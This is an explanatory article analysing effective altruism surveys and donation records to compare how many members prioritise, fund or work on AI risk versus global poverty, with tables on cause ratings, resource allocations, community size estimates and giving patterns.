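# How many effective altruists fund or work on AI risk, and how many on global poverty: what surveys and donation records show

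## Who counts as a member, and what have members been asked?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good and then donate or work accordingly. *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026), a progress report from the heads of the Centre for Effective Altruism, phrases the movement's guiding question as "How can I do the most good with my time and money?" The Centre runs the movement's main conferences and its online discussion site, the EA Forum.

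Members disagree about which problem, or "cause area", most deserves that time and money. Global health and poverty covers work to save or improve the lives of poor people now, such as handing out malaria nets. AI risk means both the danger of catastrophic harm from advanced AI and the research and policy work meant to reduce it. Funders often report it only as part of global catastrophic risks, a category that also includes pandemics and nuclear war. Surveys often list it under longtermist causes, which people usually justify by their effect on the far future. Animal welfare is another large cause area. Members use "meta" to mean work on the movement itself, such as community building and research on which causes matter most.

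A member can contribute money or work. Some donate part of an ordinary salary. Others practise earning to give, which means choosing a career for its pay to donate part of the income. Direct work means having a job in the cause itself, such as malaria researcher or AI policy analyst.

Critics often describe effective altruism as a movement about AI risk, and members often reply that most of them give to global poverty charities. Whether either claim is true depends on who counts as a member and what one measures.

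### Four ways to define a member

Effective altruism has no membership roll, so any count needs a test of membership, and the plausible tests produce groups of very different sizes.

The loosest test of membership is having given through an organisation that the movement recommends. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations to global health programmes, had more than 24,000 donors in 2017. *EA Survey 2019*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites that figure but says many of these donors probably have no involvement in effective altruism. Nobody outside the fundraising organisations can say how many such donors there are in total. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) mentions a spreadsheet that counts them, but the spreadsheet is not public.

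Taking the 10% Pledge, a promise to donate at least a tenth of one's income for life, is a stronger sign of commitment. Giving What We Can (GWWC) runs the pledge, and *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026) puts the number of pledgers at over 10,000. GWWC's *2025 Impact evaluation* puts the wider group of donors and pledgers who record gifts with the organisation at roughly 20,000. But a person can keep the pledge without ever attending an event or reading the Forum, and Rethink Priorities suspects that many pledgers do not think of themselves as part of the community.

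The other two tests rely on people's own reports of whether they identify with effective altruism and how deeply they are involved in it. Most of the survey evidence is based on one or both.

The definition of membership can nearly determine the split between AI risk and global poverty. Counting GiveWell donors as members adds thousands of people whose gifts went, almost by definition, to global health. Counting only the most involved people has the opposite effect, because support for longtermist and meta causes rises with involvement, as Moss and Schmiess found in the 2020 survey.

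### The engagement scale and the size of the movement

To measure involvement, the survey team asks respondents to place themselves on a five-point scale of engagement:

| Level | Label | What the respondent agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No engagement | Has heard of effective altruism but does not engage with its content or ideas "at all" |
| 2 | Mild | Has engaged with "a few" articles, podcasts or events, for example about five hours on a careers website |
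| 3 | Moderate | Has engaged with "multiple" items of this kind, for example regular local group events; "sometimes" considers the movement's principles in career or donation decisions |
| 4 | Considerable | Has engaged "extensively", for example by attending an EA Global conference or organising a meetup; "often" considers the principles |
| 5 | High | Is "heavily involved", perhaps leading a group or working at an aligned organisation; makes "heavy use" of the principles |

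Analysts usually call levels 4 and 5 highly engaged. Level 3 is a fairly permissive standard. In 2019, about 80% of people at that level had made a donation influenced by the movement's principles, but just under 40% had changed their career plans. Of the 456 respondents who chose level 5 that year, only 202 worked for an aligned organisation.

The best-documented estimate of the movement's size comes from the same 2019 data. Rethink Priorities used groups of roughly known size to estimate what fraction of highly engaged people had taken the survey. In a chat channel shared by staff of three organisations, 11 of the 28 people who answered a poll had taken it (39%). Among survey respondents, 613 said they belonged to the EA Forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts (40%). Another comparison used local groups, which 907 respondents said they belonged to and which had 2,124 regular attendees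 by organisers' estimates (43%). These fractions are all close to 40%, and the survey had 926 respondents at levels 4 and 5. Dividing 926 by 0.4 gives an estimate of 2,315 highly engaged people worldwide, about 1,140 of them at level 5.

The estimate for the wider community is less certain, because nobody knows what fraction of level 3 people took part. Levels 3 to 5 together included about 4,800 people if that fraction was 30%, and more than 9,600 if it was 10%. The central estimate was 6,500, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000, and most of that width comes from guessing the level 3 fraction.

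David Nash estimated that there were 500 to 2,000 members, counting people who attended several events a year or joined in online discussion, along with some staff. David Denkenberger noted that 843 of the 4,400 Giving What We Can members, or 19%, had taken the 2018 survey. If the same share of the whole community had taken it, the community would have about 13,000 members. That rate is probably too low to use, because many pledgers seem to have little contact with the community.

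A year later, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours reran the 40% method on the 2020 survey and estimated that there were about 7,400 people at levels 3 to 5, of whom about 2,600 were committed. This estimate would mean growth of 14% in a year, though its author saw a reasonable chance that the movement had not grown at all.

Newer figures exist, but they count something else. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again*, from February 2026, tallies people who used the Centre's own programmes in 2025:

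- about 58,000 were exploring effective altruism, a tier that a person could enter by viewing three pages of its introductory website;
- about 10,000 were actively involved, for instance by attending a regional conference;
- about 4,900 were starting to act on the ideas in a substantial way, with admission to an EA Global conference as the main marker;
- about 2,700 had moved into jobs that the Centre classes as high-impact.

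The tiers are nested, so the 58,000 include everyone in the tiers below. The Centre estimates that each tier grew by 20 to 25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. Comparing the 10,000 with the 7,400 of 2020 doesn't give a growth rate, because the 10,000 come from records of attendance and clicks, and the 7,400 from people's ratings of themselves. The survey evidence supports only a rough estimate of several thousand moderately involved people, with a core of two or three thousand.

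### The EA Survey

Nearly everything known about members' opinions comes from one recurring questionnaire, the EA Survey. Volunteers from two small organisations, .impact and Charity Science, ran the first one in May 2014, and Rethink Priorities runs it now. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, published in March 2015, reports that 2,408 people took the first survey, 1,146 of them gave enough data to use, and 813 of those considered themselves members of the movement. There were eight surveys in the eleven years from 2014 to 2024, with none labelled 2016, 2021 or 2023, although *Effective Altruism Survey*, the EA Forum's page on the project, calls it annual.

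Respondents to the EA Survey are self-selected. The organisers post invitations where they expect to find members and ask readers to pass them on. The 2024 invitation was open to anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was engaged with it, "however loosely". *Vaguely interested in Effective Altruism?*, the 2022 invitation on the rationalist forum LessWrong, included a separate link for sharing so that the team could track where its sample came from. As an incentive, one randomly chosen respondent gets $1,000 to donate (*Announcing EA Survey 2022*, 2022).

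No complete list of members exists, so the survey cannot draw a random sample. *EA Survey 2019 Series* warns that the survey's way of recruiting respondents favours people who subscribe to the movement's own media, which can affect every percentage it reports.

The questions have changed a good deal over the years.

| Survey | People in sample | Opinions on causes | Amounts donated | Charities donated to | Work |
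|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether aiming to earn to give |
| 2015 | At least 1,911 | – | – | – | – |
| 2017 | At least 1,160 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| 2018 | About 2,600 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| 2019 | 2,513 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Careers and skills |
| 2020 | At least 1,621 | Yes | Yes | By cause area only | Impact now or career-building |
| 2022 | 3,567 | Yes | No | No | Career strategy |
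| 2024 | 2,078 | Yes | No | No | Career strategy |

A dash means that the organisers published no separate report on the subject, though they may still have asked about it. The 2015 results, for example, came out as a single report. The "at least" figures count only the people who answered the question about gender, so the full samples were somewhat larger.

The 2019 survey was the last to ask about gifts to individual charities. The team dropped those questions in 2020 to shorten the questionnaire so that more people would take it. The 2020 report still broke donations down by cause area, but the 2022 and 2024 surveys had no donation questions at all. *EA Survey 2022* had the largest sample in the table, 3,567 people, but the 2024 sample was two-fifths smaller. Because survey data on opinions run to 2024 and survey data on gifts stop in 2020, comparing the latest figures for each means comparing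 different years and partly different people.

The column on work has a different weakness. A question about career strategy records whether someone is in research, earning to give, government and so on, but not which cause they work on, so a researcher may be studying malaria or neural networks.

Opinions on causes are the only subject the surveys have covered almost continuously. In December 2023, the team added a shorter supplementary survey, announced in *Announcing surveys on community health, causes, and harassment*. Respondents said what share of the movement's resources each cause should get, whereas in the main survey they had rated each cause separately. The 2024 survey also included a question about how to divide resources. According to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, the 2024 results on causes come from roughly 1,850 people, so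 they leave out about one in nine respondents.

The 2024 EA Survey remains the latest. It opened in December 2024, and its results came out in instalments, ending with the report on causes on 4 December 2025. In 2025 the team was planning a smaller interim survey for later that year and a full one for 2026, but no results from either have appeared. Moss, who leads the survey work at Rethink Priorities, lists no later EA Survey report among his publications, which run to late January 2026, and he still cites the 2024 data in his recent Forum comments. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Take the 2025 EA Forum user survey* (2025) asked for Forum users' views, and Rethink Wellbeing's *How Are EAs Really Doing?* covered mental health and productivity in early 2026. Neither was designed to find out which causes members fund.

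### People, dollars and working time

The share of effective altruism devoted to AI risk can be measured in people, dollars or working time.

Suppose ten members donate in a given year. Nine earn ordinary salaries and give $1,000 each, seven to a malaria charity and two to an AI safety group. The tenth has sold a company and gives $91,000 to AI safety. In this group, 70% of donors gave to global health and poverty, but only 7% of the $100,000 donated went there. "Most members give to global poverty" and "93% of the money goes to AI" are both true. If the rich donor had given to the malaria charity instead, global health and poverty would have had 80% of the donors and 98% of the money. Unequal wealth can therefore raise either cause's share of the money, depending on which one the richest donors prefer.

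Giving among members is very uneven. Respondents to the first survey reported donating $5.23 million in 2013, an average of at least $6,400 per respondent, but the median donation was $450. The imbalance is far greater when large funders are included. 80,000 Hours estimated that in early 2020 about 60% of the movement's roughly $420 million a year passed through Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving and funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

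A donor who supports both causes is counted under each, so the percentages of people supporting each cause can add up to more than 100.

Working time can differ from both. If two of the ten donors also hold full-time direct-work jobs, one on AI risk and one on animal welfare, AI risk has half the group's direct working time and global health has none, even though most of the group gives to global health. Surveys record jobs, not hours, so the nearest measure is usually a count of people in direct work, which weights half-time and full-time posts equally. The count also depends heavily on the definition of membership. In the 2024 survey, 42% of highly engaged respondents named full-time work on an impactful cause as their main way of doing good, compared with 12% of less engaged respondents, whose most common answer was giving (38%).

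## Which causes do members say deserve the most resources?

Since 2015 the EA Survey team has shown respondents a list of causes and asked how much effective altruists should prioritise each one. Respondents choose from five answers:

1. the cause should get no resources;
2. it is not a priority but should get some resources;
3. it deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities;
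4. it should be a near-top priority;
5. it should be the top priority.

The question is about what the movement as a whole should do, so the ratings don't measure respondents' own donations or jobs. A respondent who calls AI risk the top priority may give only to a malaria charity, or may give nothing.

### The 2024 ratings

Respondents to the 2024 survey rated AI risk almost the same as global health and poverty. About 70% rated each a near-top or top priority, and both had an average rating just below 4. Slightly more people put AI risk first. Between 1,795 and 1,877 people rated each cause.

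| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

Respondents can give the fifth answer, "the top priority", to several causes, and some do, since the five figures in the middle column alone add up to 106%. The gap between 35% and 30% is therefore not like an election margin, because some people gave that answer for both causes.

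Biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) had broad support, but few respondents put it first. Opinion on animal welfare was more divided. Respondents split most evenly on climate change, with 35% rating it a near-top or top priority and 38% wanting it to get few resources or none. Still, Ballan notes that at least half of respondents thought each cause deserved significant resources or more.

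Members' views are more evenly spread than the movement's public image suggests. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) links the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism to the movement's close association with fears that AI will wipe out humanity. Respondents to the 2024 survey, however, supported work on global poverty about as strongly as work on AI.

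### How AI risk caught up with global poverty

Global poverty led by a wide margin in the early surveys. In 2014, respondents could only say yes or no to each cause. *What Cause(s) Do You Support?* (Gaensbauer, 2015) copies figures from the results showing that 579 supported work on poverty and 332 supported work on AI risk. In the 2015 survey, .impact found that 37% of respondents called poverty the top priority, while 9.4% chose the runner-up, research on which causes to prioritise.

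In the 2017 survey, nearly 41% of respondents thought poverty deserved the most resources and about 16% thought AI risk did, according to McCormick's write-up. The share who wanted AI work to get no resources fell from about 16% in earlier surveys to about 6% in 2017. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 62.7% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere.

Global poverty still had the highest average rating in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, ahead of AI risk and cause prioritisation research. By 2022 it had lost that lead. In *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss (2024) compared the ratings that each person gave to different causes and found that respondents were about as likely to rate global poverty above AI risk as below it. Biosecurity was roughly level with both. Between 2022 and 2024, average ratings rose only for AI risk and animal welfare.

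Global poverty has kept broad support. The share of respondents who rated it a top or near-top priority was 65% in 2018, 62% in 2019 and about 70% in 2024, though the share who put it first fell from nearly 41% in 2017 to 30% in 2024. The share who rated AI risk a top or near-top priority rose from between 44% and 49% in 2019 to about 70% in 2024. AI risk seems to have caught up mostly because more respondents came to support it, while some of global poverty's supporters moved it from first place to near the top.

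These comparisons are rough because the team kept changing the list of causes. Politics was an option in 2015 and 2017 but not later. In 2018 the team added biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential. A new option can draw top ratings away from an old one even if nobody's views change.

### Have members changed their minds?

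Average ratings can change because people change their minds or because different people answer. To separate the two, Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched the responses of 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. Of these, 36 raised AI risk to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from that level, a net gain of 29. For global poverty, 9 raised it to that level and 17 lowered it, a net loss of 8. Thirty-five people stopped calling poverty the single top priority, and 11 started to.

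So some members did change their minds, mostly in AI's favour. But the sample is only 184 people, all of whom were still involved enough to answer in 2017, so it would miss anyone who cared about poverty and drifted away as the movement turned towards AI.

Hurford and Barnett also compared long-standing members with newcomers. In the 2017 data, people who had heard of effective altruism by 2013 gave lower priority to poverty and higher priority to AI risk than people who arrived later. This pattern would appear if members gradually shifted from poverty to AI risk. But in the 2015 survey, newcomers gave poverty lower priority than long-standing members did, so the newcomers of 2017 may already have differed from earlier newcomers when they joined.

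In 2019 the survey team asked people whether they had most prioritised a different cause when they first got involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said yes. Rethink Priorities sorted 784 descriptions of the original cause and found that 57% named global poverty, with climate change second at 11%. By that count, roughly 450 people, or 23% of everyone who answered the question, had moved away from global poverty.

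The team didn't ask these people which cause they had moved to, so the analysts inferred it from the broad area each person chose elsewhere in the questionnaire. A little over half chose the long-term future. Among those who had started with global poverty, AI risk was the most common current top priority, but well short of a majority chose it. The rest chose a range of other causes.

Most people who switched causes had started with global poverty, as expected given how many newcomers start there. Few people had switched to global poverty from another cause. Of those who chose it as their broad area in 2019, 84% had never changed cause, whereas 55% of those who chose the long-term future had started with something else.

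The share of highly engaged respondents also rose, from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. Because they rate AI risk more highly than other respondents do, this would have raised its average rating even if nobody had changed their mind. But Elsey and Moss found that AI risk gained support among both more and less engaged respondents over those years, so the changing mix can explain only part of the rise.

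### Dividing a fixed budget

On the five-point scale, a respondent can be generous to every cause. The allocation question in the 2023 supplementary survey forced a trade-off. About 600 people took that survey, though not all of them answered the question. Their average allocations were:

| Cause | Share of resources |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farmed animal welfare | 18.7% |
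| Existential risks other than AI | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

Global health led AI risk more clearly here than in the ratings. Using a statistical model, Elsey and Moss estimated that about half of respondents would give global health their largest or joint-largest share, compared with 37% for AI risk.

The 2024 survey used broader categories. On average, respondents said 36.6% of resources should go to near-term causes focused on humans, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to near-term causes focused on animals and 10.0% to anything else. (The total exceeds 100% because the team averaged each category over only the people who had filled it in.) Individual answers varied widely, and every category had a few respondents who gave it everything and some who gave it nothing.

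These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023 because the 2024 categories are broader. The near-term human category includes mental health as well as global poverty, so its 36.6% doesn't mean that global health gained seven points in a year. The longtermist category covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. In 2023, respondents gave AI risk about three-fifths of the resources they allocated to AI and other existential risks combined. If that proportion held in 2024, AI would have had about 21% of all resources, but the 2024 survey didn't ask respondents how much they would allocate to AI alone.

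### Engagement and cause preference

A respondent's engagement with the movement predicts these answers far better than age, gender or student status. In 2024, highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term human ones. The 25 respondents to Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, a poll at a meeting of the movement's leaders, would give 45.2% to longtermist causes.

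The near-tie in the 2024 averages therefore depends on who took the survey. Judging from those averages, about 57% of the people who answered the allocation question were highly engaged, compared with only about 36% of the community in the central 2019 estimate of the movement's size. Reweighting the 2024 answers to match that estimate gives near-term human causes about 40% of resources and longtermist causes about 33%. These figures are rough because the community has changed since 2019, but a sample with fewer highly engaged people would have put near-term human causes clearly ahead.

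The ratings show a similar divide. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% gave it only to near-term human causes such as global poverty. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%.

Other traits matter less. In the 2019 survey, when members had to choose one broad area, men leaned towards the long-term future, while more women chose global poverty than any other area. Members of LessWrong were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future, after the analysts allowed for other differences. Yet Rethink Priorities' statistical models, which used engagement, group membership, diet and demographics, explained at most about 15% of the variation in preferences. Global poverty is still the top choice of many heavily involved members, and many casual members put AI risk first.

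Members also disagree about what the engagement scale measures. Grayden, a commenter on the 2022 results, argued that it favours people who do direct work inside the movement, so an equally committed person who works in international development outside the movement counts as less engaged. The wording of the scale partly supports this, since its top level includes working at an aligned organisation as an example. The survey team agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment or impact, but replied that the pattern also appears with other signs of involvement. For example, respondents who have taken the 10% Pledge lean more towards longtermist causes than those who haven't.

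People who already care about AI risk may get more involved because they find more jobs and colleagues in the movement, so the link doesn't show that involvement changes anyone's mind. Another commenter, Devon, argued that we should expect longtermist work to have many advocates because it receives most of the funding for community building. The survey team replied that it doubted funding leads so directly to influence, and suspected that the support of prominent members has some effect of its own.

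### How the grouping of causes decides the winner

In 2019, global poverty received more top-priority ratings than any other single cause, with climate change second and AI risk third. Respondents were also asked to choose just one of five broad areas: global poverty, animal welfare, meta, the long-term future (including catastrophic and existential risks) or other. The long-term future was the most common choice, with 40.8% of the 2,024 answers.

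Vote-splitting is part of the explanation. The longer list divided threats to humanity's future into AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, but kept global poverty as a single cause. It could just as well have divided poverty into health, education and cash transfers. When Rethink Priorities combined the four threats and counted each supporter once, the gap narrowed a good deal, but global poverty stayed ahead.

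The long-term future overtook global poverty only when people whose favourite cause had no area of its own had to pick one. Of the respondents who had rated climate change a top priority, 46% chose the long-term future, as did 35% of those who had rated cause prioritisation research a top priority. Global poverty gained fewer supporters from this group, though it kept 87% of its own and was the most common choice among people who had put mental health first.

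Climate change is especially hard to classify. Among respondents in 2018 who considered themselves effective altruists, the top-priority ratings add up to 28% for global catastrophic risks, 27% for global poverty and 27% for meta. Counting climate change as a catastrophic risk would raise the first figure to 41%, but it could equally count as a poverty problem, since many of the people it harms live in poor countries.

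The ranking of causes in the 2023 allocations also depends on how they are grouped. Global health had the largest share of any single cause, at 29.7%, but AI risk and other existential risks together had 39.2%. Farmed and wild animals together had 23.8%, slightly more than AI risk alone. The ungrouped figures are better for comparing AI risk with global poverty. The 40.8% who chose the long-term future in 2019 included people who cared mainly about pandemics, nuclear war or the climate, so that number overstates support for AI work.

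### Is AI risk a longtermist cause?

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-term future matter most. A commenter called JWS objected to the survey team's use of the word for a set of causes. People can have other reasons to support those causes, since nuclear war and pandemics threaten people alive now, and many people who work on AI risk expect the danger within years. Conversely, someone could promote economic growth in poor countries for the sake of future generations. JWS feared the label would entrench a division that doesn't match what members believe.

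Rethink Priorities justifies the grouping with a factor analysis of the 2020 survey, a technique for finding which answers tend to rise and fall together. People who rated one existential risk highly tended to rate the others highly too, and support for global poverty tended to go with support for mental health. In 2022, respondents who favoured the first group of causes over the second also tended to agree that the long-term future is "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good". The correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

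But comfort with low-probability, high-impact projects predicted the preference about equally well. The team thinks people disagree about these causes more because of how they handle evidence and uncertainty than because of how much they care about the far future.

Many people evidently support work on these risks without being longtermists. In 2022, 63.6% of respondents gave their highest rating to at least one cause that Elsey and Moss classed as longtermist, but only 46% agreed with the longtermist statement, and 37% disagreed. So at least one respondent in six gave such a cause their highest rating without agreeing with the statement. By 2024, average agreement with the statement had fallen slightly, while ratings of AI risk had risen.

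The label could also have distorted the 2024 allocations, though probably not by much. If people who expect dangerous AI soon had counted it as a near-term human cause, the 36.6% for that category would include some support for AI work. But the questionnaire described the longtermist category as "including global catastrophic risks", and respondents who rated AI risk highly gave the longtermist category almost twice as much as those who rated it low, and gave less to the near-term categories.

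## What share of members give to global poverty charities, and what share to AI charities?

In the 2020 EA Survey, 62% of the respondents who said where they donated in 2019 had given to global poverty charities, and 18.2% had given to a category that Rethink Priorities called "long term and AI". These are the latest survey figures on where members donate. Donors could name several charities, so some people count under more than one cause.

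| Cause | Donors | Share of the 429 people who named a cause | Dollars | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 266 | 62% | $1,703,870 | $6,400 |
| Animals | 117 | 27.3% | $645,086 | $5,500 |
| Long term and AI | 78 | 18.2% | $418,403 | $5,400 |
| Meta | 74 | 17.2% | $330,910 | $4,500 |
| Other | 47 | 11% | About $375,000 | $8,000 |

Global poverty charities had 3.4 times as many donors as long-term and AI charities and received 4.1 times as much money. The average amounts per donor were fairly close, so long-term and AI charities received less mostly because they had fewer donors.

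### What counted as an AI gift

The "long term and AI" category is only a rough measure of giving to AI work. The analysis code in Rethink Priorities' *Donation*, a longer online version of the 2020 report, shows that it covered just two recipients. They were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on AI risk, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants for AI safety and other longtermist projects. If a respondent wrote in another AI charity, the gift went into the "other" row.

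This could have hidden some AI donors, but not enough to change the ranking. Even if all 47 people in the "other" row gave to AI charities and none was already among the 78 AI donors, only 29% of the people who named a cause would have given to AI, less than half the share for global poverty. AI charities would have received about $794,000, also less than half the global poverty total. The true figures are almost certainly lower, because the code counts one global health fund under both "other" and global poverty.

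Rethink Priorities also reports that 26.9% of individual gifts in the data went to global poverty and 5.6% to long-term and AI charities. These percentages look too low, since the shares for the four main causes add up to only 49%. The code seems to have counted most gifts twice in the total, once in the donor's own currency and once in dollars. If so, the real shares are about twice as large.

### Why 62% can also be 13%

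Most respondents never said where they gave. Of the 2,056 people in the 2020 sample, 1,423 answered the question about how much they had donated, and about 1,141 of those reported a gift above zero. Only 429 named a cause. The percentages depend heavily on which of these groups is the denominator:

| Denominator | People | Gave to global poverty | Gave to long term and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a cause | 429 | 62% | 18% |
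| Reported a gift above zero | About 1,141 | 23% | 7% |
| Answered the donation question | 1,423 | 19% | 5% |
| Took the survey | 2,056 | 13% | 4% |

Among donors who said where they gave, 62% gave to global poverty charities, but these donors were only a fifth of the sample. The 13% figure is a minimum for the whole sample, because it counts everyone who named no cause as having given nothing to global poverty. The survey therefore doesn't establish the common claim that most members give to global poverty charities.

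The ratio between the two causes is the same in every row. If the people who named no cause split their gifts roughly as the others did, more than three people gave to global poverty charities for each person who gave to AI charities.

The dollar figures show a similar gap. Respondents reported giving $10.7 million in total, after the team excluded one implausible answer in the billions. They assigned about $3.1 million to the four main causes, with 55% of that going to global poverty, 21% to animals, 14% to long-term and AI charities and 11% to meta. Global poverty received 16% of all reported dollars, and long-term and AI charities received 4%. The data don't show any of the other $7.6 million (71% of the total) going to these causes, but if most of it went to AI, the ranking would reverse.

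### Pledge takers gave to more causes

People who had taken the 10% Pledge were about twice as likely as others to give to AI charities. Among those who named a cause in the 2020 survey, the shares were:

| Cause | Had taken the pledge (187 people) | Had not (241 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 66% | 59% |
| Animals | 34% | 22% |
| Long term and AI | 25% | 13% |
| Meta | 24% | 12% |
| Other | 17% | 6% |

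Pledge takers gave to more of these categories than everyone else did, an average of 1.7 compared with 1.1, rather than favoring AI over global poverty. The difference in the share giving to global poverty could be due to chance, but the differences for the other categories were statistically significant. Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between the groups in the average dollars given per person to any cause.

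Pledge takers were also more likely to say where they gave. They made up 33% of the people who answered the donation question but 44% of those who named a cause. Correcting for this changes the overall shares only slightly, lowering the share giving to global poverty from 62% to about 61% and the share giving to long-term and AI charities from 18% to about 17%.

### The earlier surveys

Global poverty charities also had the most donors in the earlier surveys. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes malaria nets, was usually the most popular and was again in 2020, with 122 reported gifts.

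| Survey | Year of gifts | People who named charities | Leading charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2013 | Unclear | Against Malaria Foundation (211 donors), Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (114), GiveDirectly (101), MIRI (77) |
| 2015 | 2014 | 885 | Against Malaria Foundation, Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, GiveDirectly |
| 2017 | 2015 and 2016 | – | Against Malaria Foundation |
| 2018 | 2017 | 494 | Most donors: Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly, GiveWell and MIRI. Most money: Centre for Effective Altruism |
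| 2019 | 2018 | 749 | Against Malaria Foundation |
| 2020 | 2019 | 429 | Against Malaria Foundation |

The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative treats parasitic worm infections, and GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households. At the time of the first survey, GiveWell recommended both, along with the Against Malaria Foundation.

MIRI came fourth among charities in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, ahead of GiveWell, and was still among the four charities with the most donors in 2018. It ranked this high partly because there were few AI charities to choose from. Donors who cared about global poverty split their gifts among several well-known charities, while most AI donors probably gave to MIRI.

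The 2014 counts are useful for ranking charities but not for working out percentages. The counts for individual charities add up to 764 gifts, but the same report lists only 213 donors, 95 of whom gave to more than one charity. Even if those donors gave to as many charities as the report allows, they would have made only about 510 gifts. Either the two sets of figures cover different groups of people, or one of them is wrong.

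In 2015, 885 of the 2,352 respondents who considered themselves effective altruists had given to a charity connected with or recommended by the movement, according to .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*. The team didn't ask how much respondents gave to each charity, so there are no dollar totals by cause for that year.

The 2017 survey had the weakest result for AI. Far-future charities received less money than any other cause area, perhaps partly because the questionnaire listed only two of them. Among donors, 10.9% of men and 1.6% of women had given to a far-future charity, while 50.6% of men and 46% of women had given to a poverty charity. The gap was probably wider than these figures suggest, because the analysts counted GiveWell as a cause prioritisation group. In 2020 they counted gifts to GiveWell as gifts to global poverty.

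The share of donors who gave to AI charities seems to have risen after that, from no more than 11% in the 2017 survey to 18% in the 2020 survey. The size of the increase is uncertain because the team changed its categories between the surveys and the 2020 figure covers only people who named a cause.

### The 39% in the 2019 report

People who argue that members mostly give to global health have often cited the 2019 survey. In the survey's summary, Rethink Priorities ranked global poverty first among causes, at "39% of those who reported donations to specific charities".

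This could mean that 39% of the donors gave to global poverty, or that global poverty received 39% of the dollars. The words "of those who" suggest people, but the figure appears in the summary as evidence about the "amount of donations", which suggests money. If the figure refers to people, the share of donors giving to global poverty rose from 39% to 62% in one year, which seems unlikely unless the team changed how it classified charities. A share of dollars fits better with the 2020 results, in which global poverty received about half of the money that donors assigned to any category. It also fits the team's finding that meta charities had the largest average gift in 2019, since large gifts to meta would reduce global poverty's share of the dollars. Neither point settles the question, so the 39% can't safely be compared with the 62%.

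Whichever meaning is right, the figure covers less than half of the donors, because only 749 of the 1,745 people who reported donating named the charities they gave to. Rethink Priorities advised caution about the totals for individual charities.

### How much members give

The typical member gives a modest amount. In the 2020 survey, the median gift was $528, counting people who reported giving nothing. A gift of $1,000 was enough to put someone in the top 41% of those who answered, and about $10,000 put them in the top tenth. The median has stayed in the hundreds of dollars throughout the surveys:

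| Year of gifts | Total reported | Median gift | Median share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $5.2 million | $450 | 3.2% |
| 2014 | $6.8 million | $330 | – |
| 2015 | $6.6 million | $250 | – |
| 2016 | $9.8 million | $655 | 4.3% |
| 2017 | About $18 million | – | – |
| 2018 | $16.1 million | $684 | 3.2% |
| 2019 | $10.7 million | $528 | 3.0% |

The income shares for 2013 and 2016 leave out people who earned less than $10,000. The totals are weak evidence of whether members became more generous, since they depend on how many people answered and whether a few very rich donors were among them.

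Many respondents gave little because they were students or had only just joined. In the 2019 survey, 146 people who reported giving nothing left a comment about it. About 39% of them said they were students, and 20% said their income was too low. Another 10% planned to give later, and 8% said they donated in kind, for example by working for an organisation in the movement.

The effect of newcomers was especially large in 2015, when 37% of respondents had first got involved that year but were reporting what they gave the year before. A member of the .impact team later calculated that the 467 people who had been involved since 2013 or earlier gave a median of $1,500, compared with $330 for the whole sample. Some of this difference may be because less committed people had already left.

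Student status and low pay don't fully explain low giving. In 2020, people who worked full-time, earned more than $10,000 and weren't students gave a median of 2.9% of their income, and about 24% of them gave at least a tenth.

Pledge takers gave a larger share of their income than other members, but often less than a tenth. In the 2020 survey, 40% of people who had ever taken the 10% Pledge reported giving at least 10% of their income the previous year, compared with 11% of everyone else. In earlier surveys, the figure for pledge takers was between 35% and 40%. Not all of the others broke their pledge, since some had taken it only after the year in question, some may have formally ended it, and students could keep it by giving 1%. The median pledge taker in the 2019 survey gave 8.9% of income, according to Rethink Priorities.

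Members also tended to plan larger gifts than they later reported. In the 2019 survey, the median planned gift for that year was $1,075, about twice the median gift reported in the next survey. But the 441 people whom Rethink Priorities could match across both surveys reported giving slightly more than they had planned, with a median difference of $68. Rethink Priorities suspects that people who had kept to their plans were more likely to take the next survey.

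### People earning to give

Among respondents to the 2020 survey who stated their career, the roughly 15% who were earning to give in for-profit jobs gave nearly half of the money donated. The 8% who worked for non-profits in the movement gave 12%, so people doing direct work didn't obviously donate less.

The pattern was even stronger in the 2017 survey. Thomas, who wrote up the results, found that 405 people who were earning to give, or planned to, donated 63% of the total in 2015 and 57% in 2016.

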